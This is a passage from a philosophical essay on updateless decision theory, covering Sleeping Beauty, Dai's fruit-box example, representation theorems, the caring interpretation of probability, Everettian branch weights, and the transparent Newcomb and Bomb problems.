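An agent who chooses among policies can handle both versions, so her method can't be CDT with better beliefs about where she is. A causal decision theorist will probably answer that this predictor rewards how an agent chooses rather than what she chooses, which makes the problem unfair in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares tried to define. That reply is stronger here than in Newcomb's problem, because this predictor rewards randomizing for its own sake.

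### From "not needed" to "less basic"

The cases support the second strength of the priority claim as a thesis about action. Once the driver's payoffs are fixed, or Beauty has decided whether to add or average, the best policy follows from probabilities that nobody disputes. Some defenders go further and suggest that if the agent never needs a self-locating probability, such probabilities are less basic than policies, or perhaps don't exist.

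That inference is weak. A doctor with a drug that cures either of two diseases doesn't need to know which one her patient has, but that doesn't make her diagnosis less basic than her prescription. The patient still has one disease and not the other. In the discussion of cousin_it's explanation of UDT, the core idea is that Beauty can *act as if* there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday, though according to the same explanation there is of course such a fact. Where there is a fact, a person can have better or worse evidence about it.

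The coloured rooms show another problem with the inference, which is that it applies equally to probabilities that are clearly correct. In the version with the urn, a follower of UDT refuses the deal without using the 90%, just as she does in the version with copies. But someone who has drawn a green ball clearly should be 90% confident of heads. If a probability became less basic whenever an agent could choose well without it, every posterior would become less basic, including the commuter's 0.75 for rain after a forecast of rain.

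Those who think evidence settles the matter have arguments that don't mention bets. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, defends 1/3 by imagining that Beauty has a lucid dream on each day of the experiment. She can then reach 1/3 using only ordinary conditionalization, equal credence in possibilities that her evidence doesn't distinguish, and the rule that credence should match a known chance. Halfers reply that she knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that an evidential decision theorist who updates on her own existence may bet badly by the standard of the prior, but denies that this counts against her credences, which have their own epistemic justification.

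A defender of the priority claim can answer that the usual tests of a credence differ here in a suspicious way. For tails, counting tosses gives 1/2 and counting wakings gives 2/3, and measures of accuracy differ in the same way. Let t be Beauty's credence in tails, and measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth. If we add up the inaccuracy of all her wakings, the expected total is 1/2 × t² + 1/2 × 2(1 − t)², which is lowest at t = 2/3. If we average over the wakings in each experiment, the factor of 2 disappears and the best credence is 1/2. Armstrong's two Beauties would pay these same two amounts for a ticket. Appealing to accuracy instead of money therefore doesn't help the critic, who still has to say whether a mistake made twice is twice as bad.

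This is a much better reason than dispensability to doubt that Beauty's credence has a single right value. The doubt doesn't apply to the voter's 90%, because the urn version involves no such choice of what to count. But the reason isn't conclusive, because both ways of scoring accuracy assess a policy for forming beliefs, whereas Ackermans and the halfers disagree about what Beauty's evidence supports on a single waking. Neither side has to accept that a score summed over several wakings could settle that disagreement.

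## Three boxes of fruit: preferences that contain no probabilities

An agent may take one of three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds whichever of the two fruits a coin flip picked. Dai gave this example in the discussion of his post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). He thought that an agent could reasonably choose the third box, and that an agent who did would have no probability for how the coin had landed. The example is the best test of the third strength of the priority claim, which holds that even the prior measures caring, not belief.

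Nobody who maximizes expected utility over fruit takes the third box. Let a and o be the utilities of an apple and an orange, c the cost of a penny, and p any probability that the box holds an apple. Then:

- pa + (1 − p)o − c ≤ max(a, o) − c, because an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers.
- max(a, o) − c < max(a, o), because a penny is worth something.

So the transparent box with the fruit she likes at least as much is always better, whatever p is.

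In its most general form, UDT allows the choice. The agent's utility function then covers the histories of all the worlds together, so she can care about how what happens in one world combines with what happens in another. Here there are two worlds. In P1 the coin landed heads and the third box holds an apple, and in P2 it landed tails and the box holds an orange. Suppose she values a pair of different fruits at 2, a pair of matching fruits at 1, and the penny at 0.01:

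| Choice | Fruit in P1 and P2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| First box | Apple, apple | 1 |
| Second box | Orange, orange | 1 |
| Third box | Apple, orange | 1.99 |

She pays the penny. Her preferences don't determine a probability that the coin landed heads. Dai concludes that she has no belief about whether the real world is P1 or P2.

### A fourth box

Dai soon noticed a gap in the argument. Suppose the agent wants an apple if the coin landed heads and an orange if it landed tails. The third box gives her the fruit she wants in each case, so she has a good reason to buy it even if she values each world separately. We can exclude this explanation by adding a fourth box that also costs a penny but holds an orange on heads and an apple on tails.

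If each world contributes its own term to her utility, the two opaque boxes are together worth as much as the two transparent ones, apart from the pennies. Each pair supplies one apple and one orange whether the coin lands heads or tails. She therefore can't prefer both opaque boxes to both transparent ones. But an agent who likes the fruit to differ between worlds does prefer them, since she values each opaque box at 1.99 and each transparent box at 1.

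She violates the independence axiom, which Dai states for possible worlds instead of lotteries. Let A and B be things that might happen in one possible world, and C and D things that might happen in another. Someone who prefers A and C to B and C must also prefer A and D to B and D. One commenter offered games consoles as a counterexample, because a Nintendo is better than a PlayStation for someone who has a Nintendo game, and worse for someone who has a PlayStation game. Dai answered that the console and the game belong to the same world, where nobody expects goods to be valued separately. The axiom only rules out preferences about one world that depend on what happens in another.

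Yudkowsky had argued that people who violate Independence become money pumps, from whom others can extract money through a series of trades. Dai replied that this argument seems to assume agents who violate the condition but still try to maximize expected utility. He thought a money pump generally needs circular preferences, which the fruit agent doesn't have. If she updated on learning that the coin had landed heads, she might drop P2, lose interest in variety, and regret spending her penny. An updateless agent avoids this regret because she ranks whole policies once and keeps to the best one.

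### Redescribed fruit and a spare penny

Several readers thought Dai had misunderstood expected utility, because a utility function can include anything one can specify, and the agent might like things that come in opaque boxes. Dai replied that the boxes were only a way to present a question about apples and oranges, and that three identical buttons would work as well. Others suggested that the agent might want a varied diet. Dai answered that we can suppose the universe ends right after she eats the fruit.

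A more careful critic could make the agent's choice maximize expected utility by describing the outcomes in greater detail, but this wouldn't give her a belief about the coin. In P1 she would get "an apple, in a case where tails would have brought an orange", which she can value at 2. Each outcome described this way includes the whole pair of fruits, so its utility is the same in both worlds. The expected utility of her choice is then p × 2 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 for every p, so the probability the critic has added makes no difference to anything she does.

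Another participant noted that an agent who can afford the third box already has a penny, which she could flip to choose between the first two boxes and then keep. Whether this works depends on which worlds she cares about. If P1 and P2 differ only in how the *other* person's coin landed, her own penny lands the same way in both, so she gets the same fruit in each. If she also cares about worlds where her penny lands differently, flipping it gives her the variety she wants. The third box is then no longer her best option, but she still strictly prefers flipping a coin to taking either fruit, which an agent who maximizes expected utility over fruit would never do.

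The preference is odd but not obviously incoherent. It resembles a parent's wish for her two children to have different toys, when she doesn't mind who gets which. But both children exist, whereas if only one of the two worlds is real, the agent is paying for a relation between her actual fruit and one that doesn't exist. Someone who refuses to pay Omega for the sake of a world that isn't real will see no better reason to make this purchase.

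### What has to be added

Probabilities come back, according to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, when an agent's preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others. Given some conditions of consistency and continuity, her utility is then a sum with one term per world. To separate each term into a probability and a utility, we need to assume something more. Suppose the terms are:

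| | Apple | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 6 | 2 |
| Tails | 3 | 1 |

She might give heads a probability of 2/3 and value an apple at 9 and an orange at 3 in either world. She could also think heads and tails equally likely but care twice as much about fruit in the heads world. Both accounts fit her choices equally well, so we can pick out the first only by assuming that a fruit has the same utility in every world.

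Leonard Savage's *representation theorem* of 1954, the classic derivation of probability from preference, includes both ingredients. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, Savage starts with consequences, states outside the agent's control, and acts, which are functions from states to consequences. The agent ranks all the acts. If her ranking satisfies his axioms, there is a unique probability measure and a utility function such that she ranks acts by expected utility. Savage's counterpart to Independence is the *sure-thing principle*, which requires that her preference between two acts depend only on the states where their consequences differ. The fruit agent violates it, because she prefers an apple on heads if she would get an orange on tails, and an orange on heads if she would get an apple on tails.

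Savage also requires her to rank *every* function from states to consequences. She must have an opinion about an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if she thinks no such act is possible. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a framework in the 1960s in which she ranks propositions instead, including propositions about what she will do, and leaves out any she considers impossible. Their main axiom is *averaging*, which places "one or the other" of two mutually exclusive propositions between them in value. If she prefers one museum to another, she must rank visiting one or the other below a sure visit to the first and above a sure visit to the second.

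Complete class theorems, which go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, need less from the agent. They require only that she avoid *dominated* policies, ones that do worse than some alternative in every world. Under certain technical conditions, any policy that survives this test also has the highest weighted average for some set of weights on the worlds. The commuter's umbrella shows how this works:

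| Policy | Value if it rains | Value if it stays dry | Best if the weight on rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never carry | −10 | 0 | Below 0.045 |
| Carry only on a forecast of rain | −3.33 | −0.31 | Between 0.045 and 0.56 |
| Always carry | −2 | −2 | Above 0.56 |
| Carry only on a forecast of dry weather | −8.67 | −1.69 | Never |

The last policy is worse than the second in both kinds of weather. Each of the others is best for some range of weights, so anyone who avoids the last policy behaves as if she had a probability for rain. The argument shows that suitable weights exist, but not that they are beliefs or that any particular weights are correct. In counterfactual mugging, neither paying nor refusing is ruled out, because refusing is best for an agent whose weight on heads is below about 0.0099 and paying is best for any higher weight.

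The advice not to choose something that is worse in every case, from which we seem to have derived probability, is less modest than it seems, because it assumes that we value each world separately. If we do, the third box is dominated. If the agent likes apples at least as much as oranges, the first box is better by a penny on heads and by at least a penny on tails. If she prefers oranges, the second box is better in the same way. But the fruit agent doesn't value each world separately, so she denies that the third box is worse in every case. Complete class theorems therefore start from an assumption she rejects.

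### The same preferences with different beliefs

Dai is not alone in deriving probability from preference. Easwaran calls this the orthodox view in decision theory and attributes it to Savage and Jeffrey. On this view, preferences are fundamental, and probabilities and utilities are mathematical constructs that summarize them. Having certain probabilities is the same thing as having preferences with a certain structure, so an agent doesn't consult her probabilities to find out what to prefer.

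UDT adds three things to this. Its agent ranks combinations of histories across all the worlds and doesn't revise the ranking after observations, so any probabilities we extract from the ranking are fixed priors. She may also violate Independence, in which case there are no probabilities to extract. When there are probabilities, Dai proposes reading them as degrees of caring, while an orthodox theorist still calls them degrees of belief.

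The last step is easier to accept once one sees how loosely preferences determine beliefs. Dai credits Nesov with the observation that a probability function and a utility function can be turned into two probability functions, which can then be mixed until nobody can say which holds the beliefs and which the values. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, something similar happens even with well-behaved preferences. Suppose an agent thinks a good world and a bad world equally likely, and gives them utilities of 1 and −1. Multiply each world's probability by 1 plus half its utility, and divide its utility by the same factor:

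| | Good world | Bad world |
|---|---|---|
| First description | Probability 0.5, utility 1 | Probability 0.5, utility −1 |
| Second description | Probability 0.75, utility 0.67 | Probability 0.25, utility −2 |

Both descriptions rank every proposition in the same order, however many worlds we include, as long as the factors stay positive. One describes someone neutral about her prospects, and the other an optimist who is more afraid of failure. According to a comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, we can remove the ambiguity by adding conditions, such as unbounded utilities or basic judgements about which of two things is more likely. The second condition takes some beliefs as given.

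Savage gets a unique probability because he assumes that consequences are worth the same in every state, and bets on real goods often violate that assumption. Matolcsi gives the example of hyperinflation in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. Suppose someone gives hyperinflation a probability of 10% and expects it to reduce a dollar to a tenth of its value. She will be indifferent between $1 if there is no hyperinflation and $90 if there is. An observer who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her in both cases would conclude that she gives hyperinflation a probability of 1 in 91. Matolcsi avoids this problem by imagining bets whose prize is a happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth. That works for inflation and the weather, but not for the number of alien civilizations, because one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that already has many.

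Dai points out that it matters how we divide preferences into beliefs and values, because we usually think beliefs can be mistaken but are more tolerant about values. His example is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal for an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity would want, correcting people's mistaken beliefs but treating their values with much more respect. If several divisions describe the same preferences equally well, the AI has no principled way to decide what to correct.

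Dai also tentatively suggests two reasons why people might separate probabilities from utilities the way they do. An agent with one probability function and one utility function has to update only the probability function when she learns something, whereas an agent with two probability functions would have to update both. And if people share a prior and differ mostly in their utilities, one person can tell another her conclusions without passing on all her evidence. These reasons explain why the division is useful, but they don't show that there is a fact about where to draw it.

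### From probability to preference

Easwaran builds decision theory in the opposite order, starting with credences that have their own justification and using them to explain an agent's preferences. He doubts that inconsistent preferences have much to do with the aim of believing the truth. He adds that the probability function constructed from an agent's preferences need not match how confident she really is.

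He starts from dominance and extends it with a rule. If an agent ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C. Each new kind of indifference therefore extends her preferences to more cases.

Suppose heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2, and compare a bet that pays 5 on heads and 2 on tails with a sure 3. Neither dominates the other. But if she is indifferent to moving utility from one outcome to an equally likely one, the bet is as good as 3.5 on both. That dominates 3 on both, so she should take the bet. The probabilities are a premise of this argument, because without them she couldn't tell which transfers to be indifferent to.

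Savage and Jeffrey have to assume that preferences are consistent, whereas Easwaran proves it by checking that no later step in constructing his ordering reverses an earlier one. He accepts that the ordering may leave some acts incomparable. He shows that choice doesn't have to come first, though he doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view.

Easwaran also considers an older justification of expected utility, based on the laws of large numbers. Over a long series of independent choices, someone who always maximizes expected utility will very probably end up ahead. He replies that a good series can contain bad choices, just as a good rule can require a bad act. A critic of the policy-level view could use the same reply against someone who pays Omega.

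The fruit agent chooses a dominated box, so Easwaran's starting point excludes her just as Savage's axioms do. Reversing the order of explanation therefore doesn't help, because both approaches still depend on the assumption that worlds have separate values. We may value worlds separately because we believe that only one of them is real. This explanation is at least as natural as the reverse, in which our beliefs are a by-product of valuing worlds separately. A reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes a similar point about representation theorems in general. One can prove them in several directions, and none of the proofs settles which of probability, utility and preference is more basic.

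### Weights as caring

Even an agent who satisfies Independence needs some account of what her weights mean. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai finds a difficulty with each of his four readings:

| Which worlds are real | What the weights measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One | Belief about which one it is | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive |
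| All | Belief about which one the agent is in | Before any observation she has no reason to favour one world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| All, but to different degrees | How real each one is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and she knows nothing about what determines it |
| All | How much she cares about each one | The weights are arbitrary, but values are allowed to be |

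The weights can't all be equal because there may be infinitely many worlds. Equal positive weights would then add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero.

A popular alternative is to give simpler worlds more weight. A world's weight is the chance that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces it when reading a random tape. Worlds with short programs then get most of the weight. But different universal computers give different weights, and Dai asks where the information about which one to use came from. Saying that evolution gave us our prior doesn't help. To the extent that we can trust such a prior, evolution must have approximated Bayesian updating, which needed a prior of its own.

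The caring interpretation allows for this arbitrariness. It also fits Dai's idea that expected utility maximization with Bayesian updating approximates UDT well in most situations. On this view, an agent who sees tails still cares about the heads worlds as much as she did before. Her posterior represents how much she cares about the tails worlds alone. It leaves out the heads worlds because she usually can't influence them, so it misleads her only when she can, as in counterfactual mugging.

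Caring about a world, in this sense, means counting what happens there as important, not hoping that the world is real. A person who wants to live looks both ways before crossing the street because the worlds where a bus might kill her matter to her. If she gave those worlds no weight, she would be willing to step in front of a bus. One commenter thought this reading bizarre because a person who cares about living until tomorrow doesn't give a zero probability to dying tonight, but that objection confuses caring about a world with hoping for it.

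Another commenter imagined an altruist who still cares about people in the heads worlds after learning that she isn't in one. She would be almost certain that the coin landed tails in *her* world. To explain what that certainty measures, the commenter suggested that a probability combines how much she cares about a world with how much she can influence it. That accounts for how she bets, but she also seems to know something about where she is, which is separate from her concern and influence.

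### If weights are tastes

The most common complaint about the caring measure is that it makes science a matter of preference. One commenter pointed out that in some possible worlds a god made every species separately, and asked whether, on Dai's view, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. Dai accepted much of this. He said that rationality doesn't determine the initial weights, and that choosing them is a question for moral philosophy, as the choice of utility function already is. But he denied that thinking something makes it so. Once the weights are fixed, an agent can still reason well or badly about what follows from them.

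That reply applies only to a creationist who has miscalculated. Dai can offer moral arguments to one who cares mainly about created worlds and acts accordingly, but he admits that these are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality. The reply also misdescribes the dispute as the two parties understand it. They disagree about whether *this* world has a creator, not about how much to care about worlds that have one.

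Dai gave another answer to the worry that we could put all the weights on worlds where things go well. He compared this to changing one's utility function so that everything has infinite utility, which nobody has reason to do by their current standards. There is also a limit to how much such weights could change someone's behavior. Suppose 99% of a man's caring goes to worlds where all turns out well whatever he does. Those worlds add the same amount to the value of every option, so the other 1% determines his choices, and he behaves like anyone else. His choices change only if he cares mostly about worlds where foolish acts succeed, such as worlds where every lottery ticket wins.

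Someone whose coins had landed heads about half the time asked whether this regularity still means anything under the caring measure. Take two kinds of world. In *steady* worlds, coins go on landing heads half the time. In *turning* worlds, they have done so up to now but will always land heads from tomorrow. A record of 1,000 tosses fits both equally well, so it can't change their relative weights. This is the old problem of induction, and it arises however we interpret the weights. But if the weights are beliefs, a person who expects coins to turn tomorrow is very probably wrong about something. If they measure caring, she just cares more about turning worlds than her neighbour does, and no toss tomorrow will show that either of them cared about the wrong worlds.

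Matolcsi, who accepts subjective caring, tries to give observation its authority back in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. He puts only about 0.1% of his caring on worlds because their mathematical laws are simple. The rest goes to worlds that matter to him for other reasons, such as being dramatic, beautiful or just. He then asks how much his acts can affect each kind. The world around him looks as though it runs on a few simple laws, so he can easily affect simple worlds. To affect the others, he has to suppose that the best route to them somehow runs through a place that looks simple. He gives that supposition a weight of 0.1% and then divides it by four because it is so contrived. The two amounts of influence are:

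- *Simple worlds:* 0.1% × 1 = 0.1%
- *All other worlds:* 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4 ≈ 0.025%

So about 80% of his influence is on simple worlds, though he gives them only a thousandth of his caring. He knows little about how to help the other worlds, so he lowers their share to about 1%. He admits that the numbers are more or less made up. He thinks he should perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often, but otherwise he acts much as a person with ordinary scientific beliefs would.

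This is a good answer to the charge that evidence no longer matters, but the calculation is equivalent to Bayes' rule. Someone who *believed* there was a 0.1% chance that the world was simple, and gave other worlds a 1 in 4,000 chance of looking simple, would also arrive at 80%. The factor of 1 in 4,000 functions as a likelihood, and Matolcsi needs some reason for it. If it reflects what he thinks dramatic or beautiful worlds are like, his account relies on a belief after all. If it is just another preference, the creationist can choose a different factor.

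Many people nevertheless seemed to prefer the caring measure to an objective measure of how real each world is, according to *What does probability really mean*, a forum post of December 2022 that also expresses reservations. *PSA*, another forum post, describes a debate of about two decades between the two views. It calls the caring measure unmotivated, because our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. But the objective measure has odd results too. If simpler descriptions make things more real, we should care more about people who are easier to locate in the universe. *PSA* proposes to drop the measure and add up everything that happens in all the worlds, using infinite numbers that get larger when one adds 1 to them. The total then seems to depend on the order in which one adds the worlds, so one may have to choose an order instead of a measure.

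### Caring about branches

The weights are less arbitrary in an example from physics. On the *Everett*, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Standard quantum mechanics uses the *Born rule* to give each outcome a probability equal to the squared size of a number called its amplitude. Price (2008) describes two long-standing complaints about the Everett interpretation: that it can't make sense of probability at all when every possible outcome occurs, and that it can't explain why probability should follow the Born rule.

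Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answers the first complaint without appealing to uncertainty. An agent who knows the physics and is about to make a measurement knows exactly what will happen. She will have a successor in every branch, and she has the same reasons to care about all of these futures that an ordinary person has to care about her only one. Greaves proposes that she care about them in proportion to the squared amplitudes of their branches, so that the probabilities in her decisions are degrees of caring.

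Suppose a measurement has two outcomes with squared amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.1, and a bet gives the agent 1 in the first branch and costs her 5 in the second. By Greaves's principle, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so she accepts. If she cared equally about both branches, it would be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, and she would refuse. Greaves points out that the agent can't set her weights by counting branches, because the number of branches isn't well defined.

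The proposal resembles Dai's fourth reading, with two important differences. Greaves's agent cares about branches that grow out of her own present, while Dai's agent may care about worlds with no physical connection to her. Greaves also thinks rationality requires one particular set of weights, given by the physics, so an Everettian who cared only about the branches where she wins would be making a mistake.

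It is hard to say why she would be making one. The physicist David Deutsch, and David Wallace after him, tried to derive the Born rule from the axioms of decision theory. They needed a further assumption, *measurement neutrality*, which says that an agent doesn't mind how someone carries out a measurement as long as the quantity measured, the state and the rewards are the same. Greaves thinks this assumption is plausible for someone who is uncertain which outcome she will see, but not for someone who cares about all her successors, so she gives up the derivation. She accepts as more or less basic that an Everettian should act as if the Born rule were true, and keeps the decision theory to illustrate that acting this way is coherent.

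Greaves also takes the question of evidence more seriously than most supporters of caring. Without weights, the Everett view predicts little more for any one branch than that anything possible may happen, and no observation could support such a theory. Physicists normally count a theory as confirmed when they observe something it gave a high probability. Greaves suggests that an Everettian can do so when the observed results belong to a class of branches with a high total weight. She calls this account of confirmation plausible but not self-evident, and caring more about some branches does seem a strange reason to believe a theory. It is less strange for her than for Dai, because her weights come from the theory being tested rather than from the person testing it.

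### Probabilities one level up

Followers of UDT rarely use its most general form. In counterfactual mugging, they multiply the results on heads and tails by 0.5 each and add them up, which satisfies Independence. These weights obey the axioms of probability whatever we call them. A probabilist can therefore say that UDT has moved probability from the posterior to the prior without getting rid of it. But on the caring reading, she loses the claim that the numbers are *credences*, which is the part of probabilism that philosophers mainly care about.

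Even the most general form contains some probabilities, which come from the agent's mathematical intuition. Dai says that his agent has beliefs about mathematical facts but not about empirical ones, and he calls expected utility a placeholder until someone finds the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

Changing the third box shows how much depends on this placeholder. Suppose the box holds an apple if the 10,000th digit of pi is even and an orange if it is odd. The digit is the same in every world, so the box gives her the same fruit in every world. Before she works out the digit, she gives each parity a probability of 1/2. The box is then equally likely to give ⟨apple, apple⟩ or ⟨orange, orange⟩, so it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and she takes a free fruit instead. She pays a penny to have her fruit depend on a coin but not on a digit of pi, though she is equally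 unable to say what is in either box. Even if her attitude to the coin contains no belief because she cares about both worlds, her attitude to the digit does contain one, and it obeys the ordinary rules of expected utility. The third strength of the priority claim therefore covers, at most, beliefs about which world is real.

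## The visible empty box and the bomb: whether policies and acts pose different questions

A critic of updateless choice can grant that paying Omega is the best policy and still refuse to pay. She can argue that CDT and EDT are theories about which *act* is best, and that recommending a policy answers a different question. If she is right, the two camps don't really disagree. The best tests of this idea are cases where the agent can see exactly what each act will lead to.

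### An empty box in plain view

In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, the agent can see into both boxes. The small box contains $1,000. Omega has predicted, with 99% accuracy, what she would do if she saw that the large box was empty. He put $1,000,000 in the large box if he predicted that she would leave the small one behind, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. She sees that the large box is empty.

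| | Leave the small box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the act, now that the large box is empty | 0 | 1,000 |
| Value of the policy, by the prior | 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,990 | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 |

Under both policies, she takes both boxes if the large one turns out to be full, because Omega's prediction doesn't concern that case.

Followers of CDT and EDT take the $1,000. In Newcomb's original problem, an evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box because doing so is evidence that it contains the million dollars, but here she already knows what it contains. A follower of UDT leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing, because people with her policy find a million dollars 99 times in 100.

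Her answer depends on which observation Omega's prediction is about. If he predicted only what she would do on seeing the large box *full*, her best policy would be to leave the small box in that case and take both if the large one was empty. That policy is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. A follower of UDT who saw that the large box was empty would then take the $1,000, like everyone else.

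### A bomb in the free box

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case, *Bomb*, in which following the best policy would kill the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and put nothing there otherwise. The predictor gets such predictions wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and knows that nobody will ever predict her again.

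Suppose that dying this way is as bad for her as losing $1 trillion, and that she would take Left for free if she saw no bomb there:

| | Take Left | Take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the act, now that she sees the bomb | −$1 trillion | −$100 |
| Value of the policy, by the prior | 10⁻²⁴ × (−$1 trillion) = −$0.000000000001 | About −$100 |

Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than about $10²⁶. Left can be better even if the predictor fails far more often. If she valued her life at $10 million, Left would be better whenever the predictor erred less than about once in 100,000 times. People sometimes accept risks of that size to save money, so it isn't absurd to favour this policy in advance, though it is much harder to favour it while looking at the bomb.

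MacAskill argues that taking Left violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: when an agent is certain what situation she is in and what each act will get her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. She doesn't need expected utility or any other theory to make that choice. He expects some readers to object that a good Bayesian is never certain of such things, and answers that a similar principle would hold for near certainty.

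Defenders of FDT can compare the agent to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost, but unlike the gambler, this agent can still take Right. Demski gave a more general reply in the discussion of MacAskill's critique, arguing that a decision problem should always specify how agents get into it. Bomb specifies the predictor's failure rate, so we may use that rate to judge the choice. This is a reason to consider the policy calculation, but MacAskill can accept the failure rate and deny that it matters to someone who knows how things turned out.

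Dai noticed that the story omits what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb in Left, she will take Left, and the predictor will leave it empty. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows the predictor made a mistake, and her response to the bomb could not have affected the prediction. Followers of UDT take Right in this version, so there is no conflict.

If the simulated agent sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real. If she cares only about herself, she may reason that she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is simulated, the simulation will end whatever she does. Dai conceded that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another participant replied that even a selfish person would commit to taking Left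 before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said that someone who had not committed could still think it rational to take Right, and he wasn't sure how to answer her.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* removes the ambiguity with a version called *Bomb\**. In it, Omega predicted what the agent would do on seeing exactly what she now sees, and Right holds a glitter bomb that would take her a few hours to clean up. An agent who follows UDT takes Left if she cares little enough about a one in a trillion trillion chance of death.

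### Two questions, two answers

MacAskill thinks that many of these disputes confuse a *criterion of rightness* with a *decision procedure*. In chess, the winner is whoever checkmates first, but a player who thought only about that would lose to one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. He regards CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. He says Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would earn an agent the most over her lifetime, so FDT is "not playing the same game" as its supposed rivals.

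He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. In a world where people burned its followers at the stake, he would want his child to follow any other procedure. No human brain could carry out the calculations of FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment, so in practice a collection of rough rules would work better than any of them.

MacAskill's own proposal is *Global CDT*, on which we judge acts, characters, rules and everything else by their expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Being a cooperator may have better effects because, for example, others may be able to tell what she is like, or her past behaviour may bring her new chances to cooperate. The two judgements are consistent because an act and a disposition have different effects.

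In *Coherent Care*, Demski reports a similar view from conversations with Daniel Herrmann. As Demski understands him, UDT applies EDT's standard to policies instead of acts, which is a different question, so it isn't surprising that the answer is different. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Cole Wyeth separates three subjects. *Action theory* is about choosing the best action. *Policy theory* is about choosing the best policy when the environment may be able to read it, as Omega can. *Agent theory* is about the best way to build a physical agent, including one with limited computing power. Wyeth classes FDT as policy theory and is fairly convinced that it is correct within its domain. But he thinks it beats CDT only in a very narrow range of problems, unless agents are simple programs that someone can copy perfectly.

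The essay on commitment theory separates the questions differently, by recommending the updateless act without calling it rational. Someone who has made the proposed commitment and faces Bomb\* is terrified and knows that Left will kill her, but she takes it out of loyalty to her past self. This makes her easier to understand, since people sometimes keep promises even when the consequences are terrible. It doesn't show that she should have made a commitment with no exception for bombs. The essay offers this account to make the recommendations more palatable, but it isn't the author's preferred view, because the author doubts that anyone can avoid the metaphysical questions in the end.

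The same essay uses the counterfactual mugging to argue that Global CDT reconciles the two sides less completely than it first appears to. Suppose the coin was always going to land tails and the agent hears of the game only afterwards. No act, rule or disposition that she could adopt now would have good effects, so Global CDT gives her no reason to pay. Likewise, in Bomb, having a disposition to take Left before the prediction might have saved her $100, but having it now can only lead to her death. MacAskill's distinction between acts and dispositions therefore differs from the distinction between posterior and prior. One can judge whole policies by the posterior, and doing so still conflicts with UDT.

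### Putting a procedure into a problem

In *Coherent Care*, Demski rejects the reconciliation because he thinks its supporters mistake one part of a decision problem for the whole. He uses the term *decision-point* for an agent's beliefs and utilities at some moment, together with the acts open to her. Someone who regards decision theory as a source of advice will naturally treat the decision-point as the whole problem, since a person who asks for advice is always at a particular one. Someone who designs agents will instead choose a *decision procedure*, which returns an act for every decision-point, and then see how it performs.

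For a designer, a decision problem is something that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility, perhaps with some randomness along the way. It can call the procedure as often as it likes, though it can't read the procedure's code. The transparent Newcomb problem runs as follows:

1. Omega calls the procedure on the decision-point "the large box is empty" and notes the answer.
2. He fills the large box or leaves it empty according to that answer, except that 1% of the time he gets the answer wrong.
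3. The agent looks at the boxes, and a second call to the procedure determines what she takes.

Seeing the empty box is only one part of the problem. A procedure that takes both boxes whatever it sees earns $11,000 on average. A procedure that leaves the small box when the large one is empty, and takes both when the large one is full, earns $990,990 on average.

Demski needs the wider definition because a decision-point can be perfectly coherent while the story around it is false. In the smoking lesion, an agent who follows CDT will smoke whether or not she has the lesion, so the statistics linking smoking to cancer can't be true of people like her. It seems unfair to misinform a procedure and then criticize its answer. He calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure when the beliefs supplied to it match what actually happens when we put it in, and he makes this more exact in two ways:

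- *Observation calibration.* Each call to the procedure comes with an observation. The beliefs supplied in that call must equal the true probabilities, given that observation. If the observation has probability zero, there is no restriction.
- *Subjective-state calibration.* The whole state of belief takes the place of the observation. Among the runs in which something calls the procedure with that state, the world must turn out in the proportions that the state assigns.

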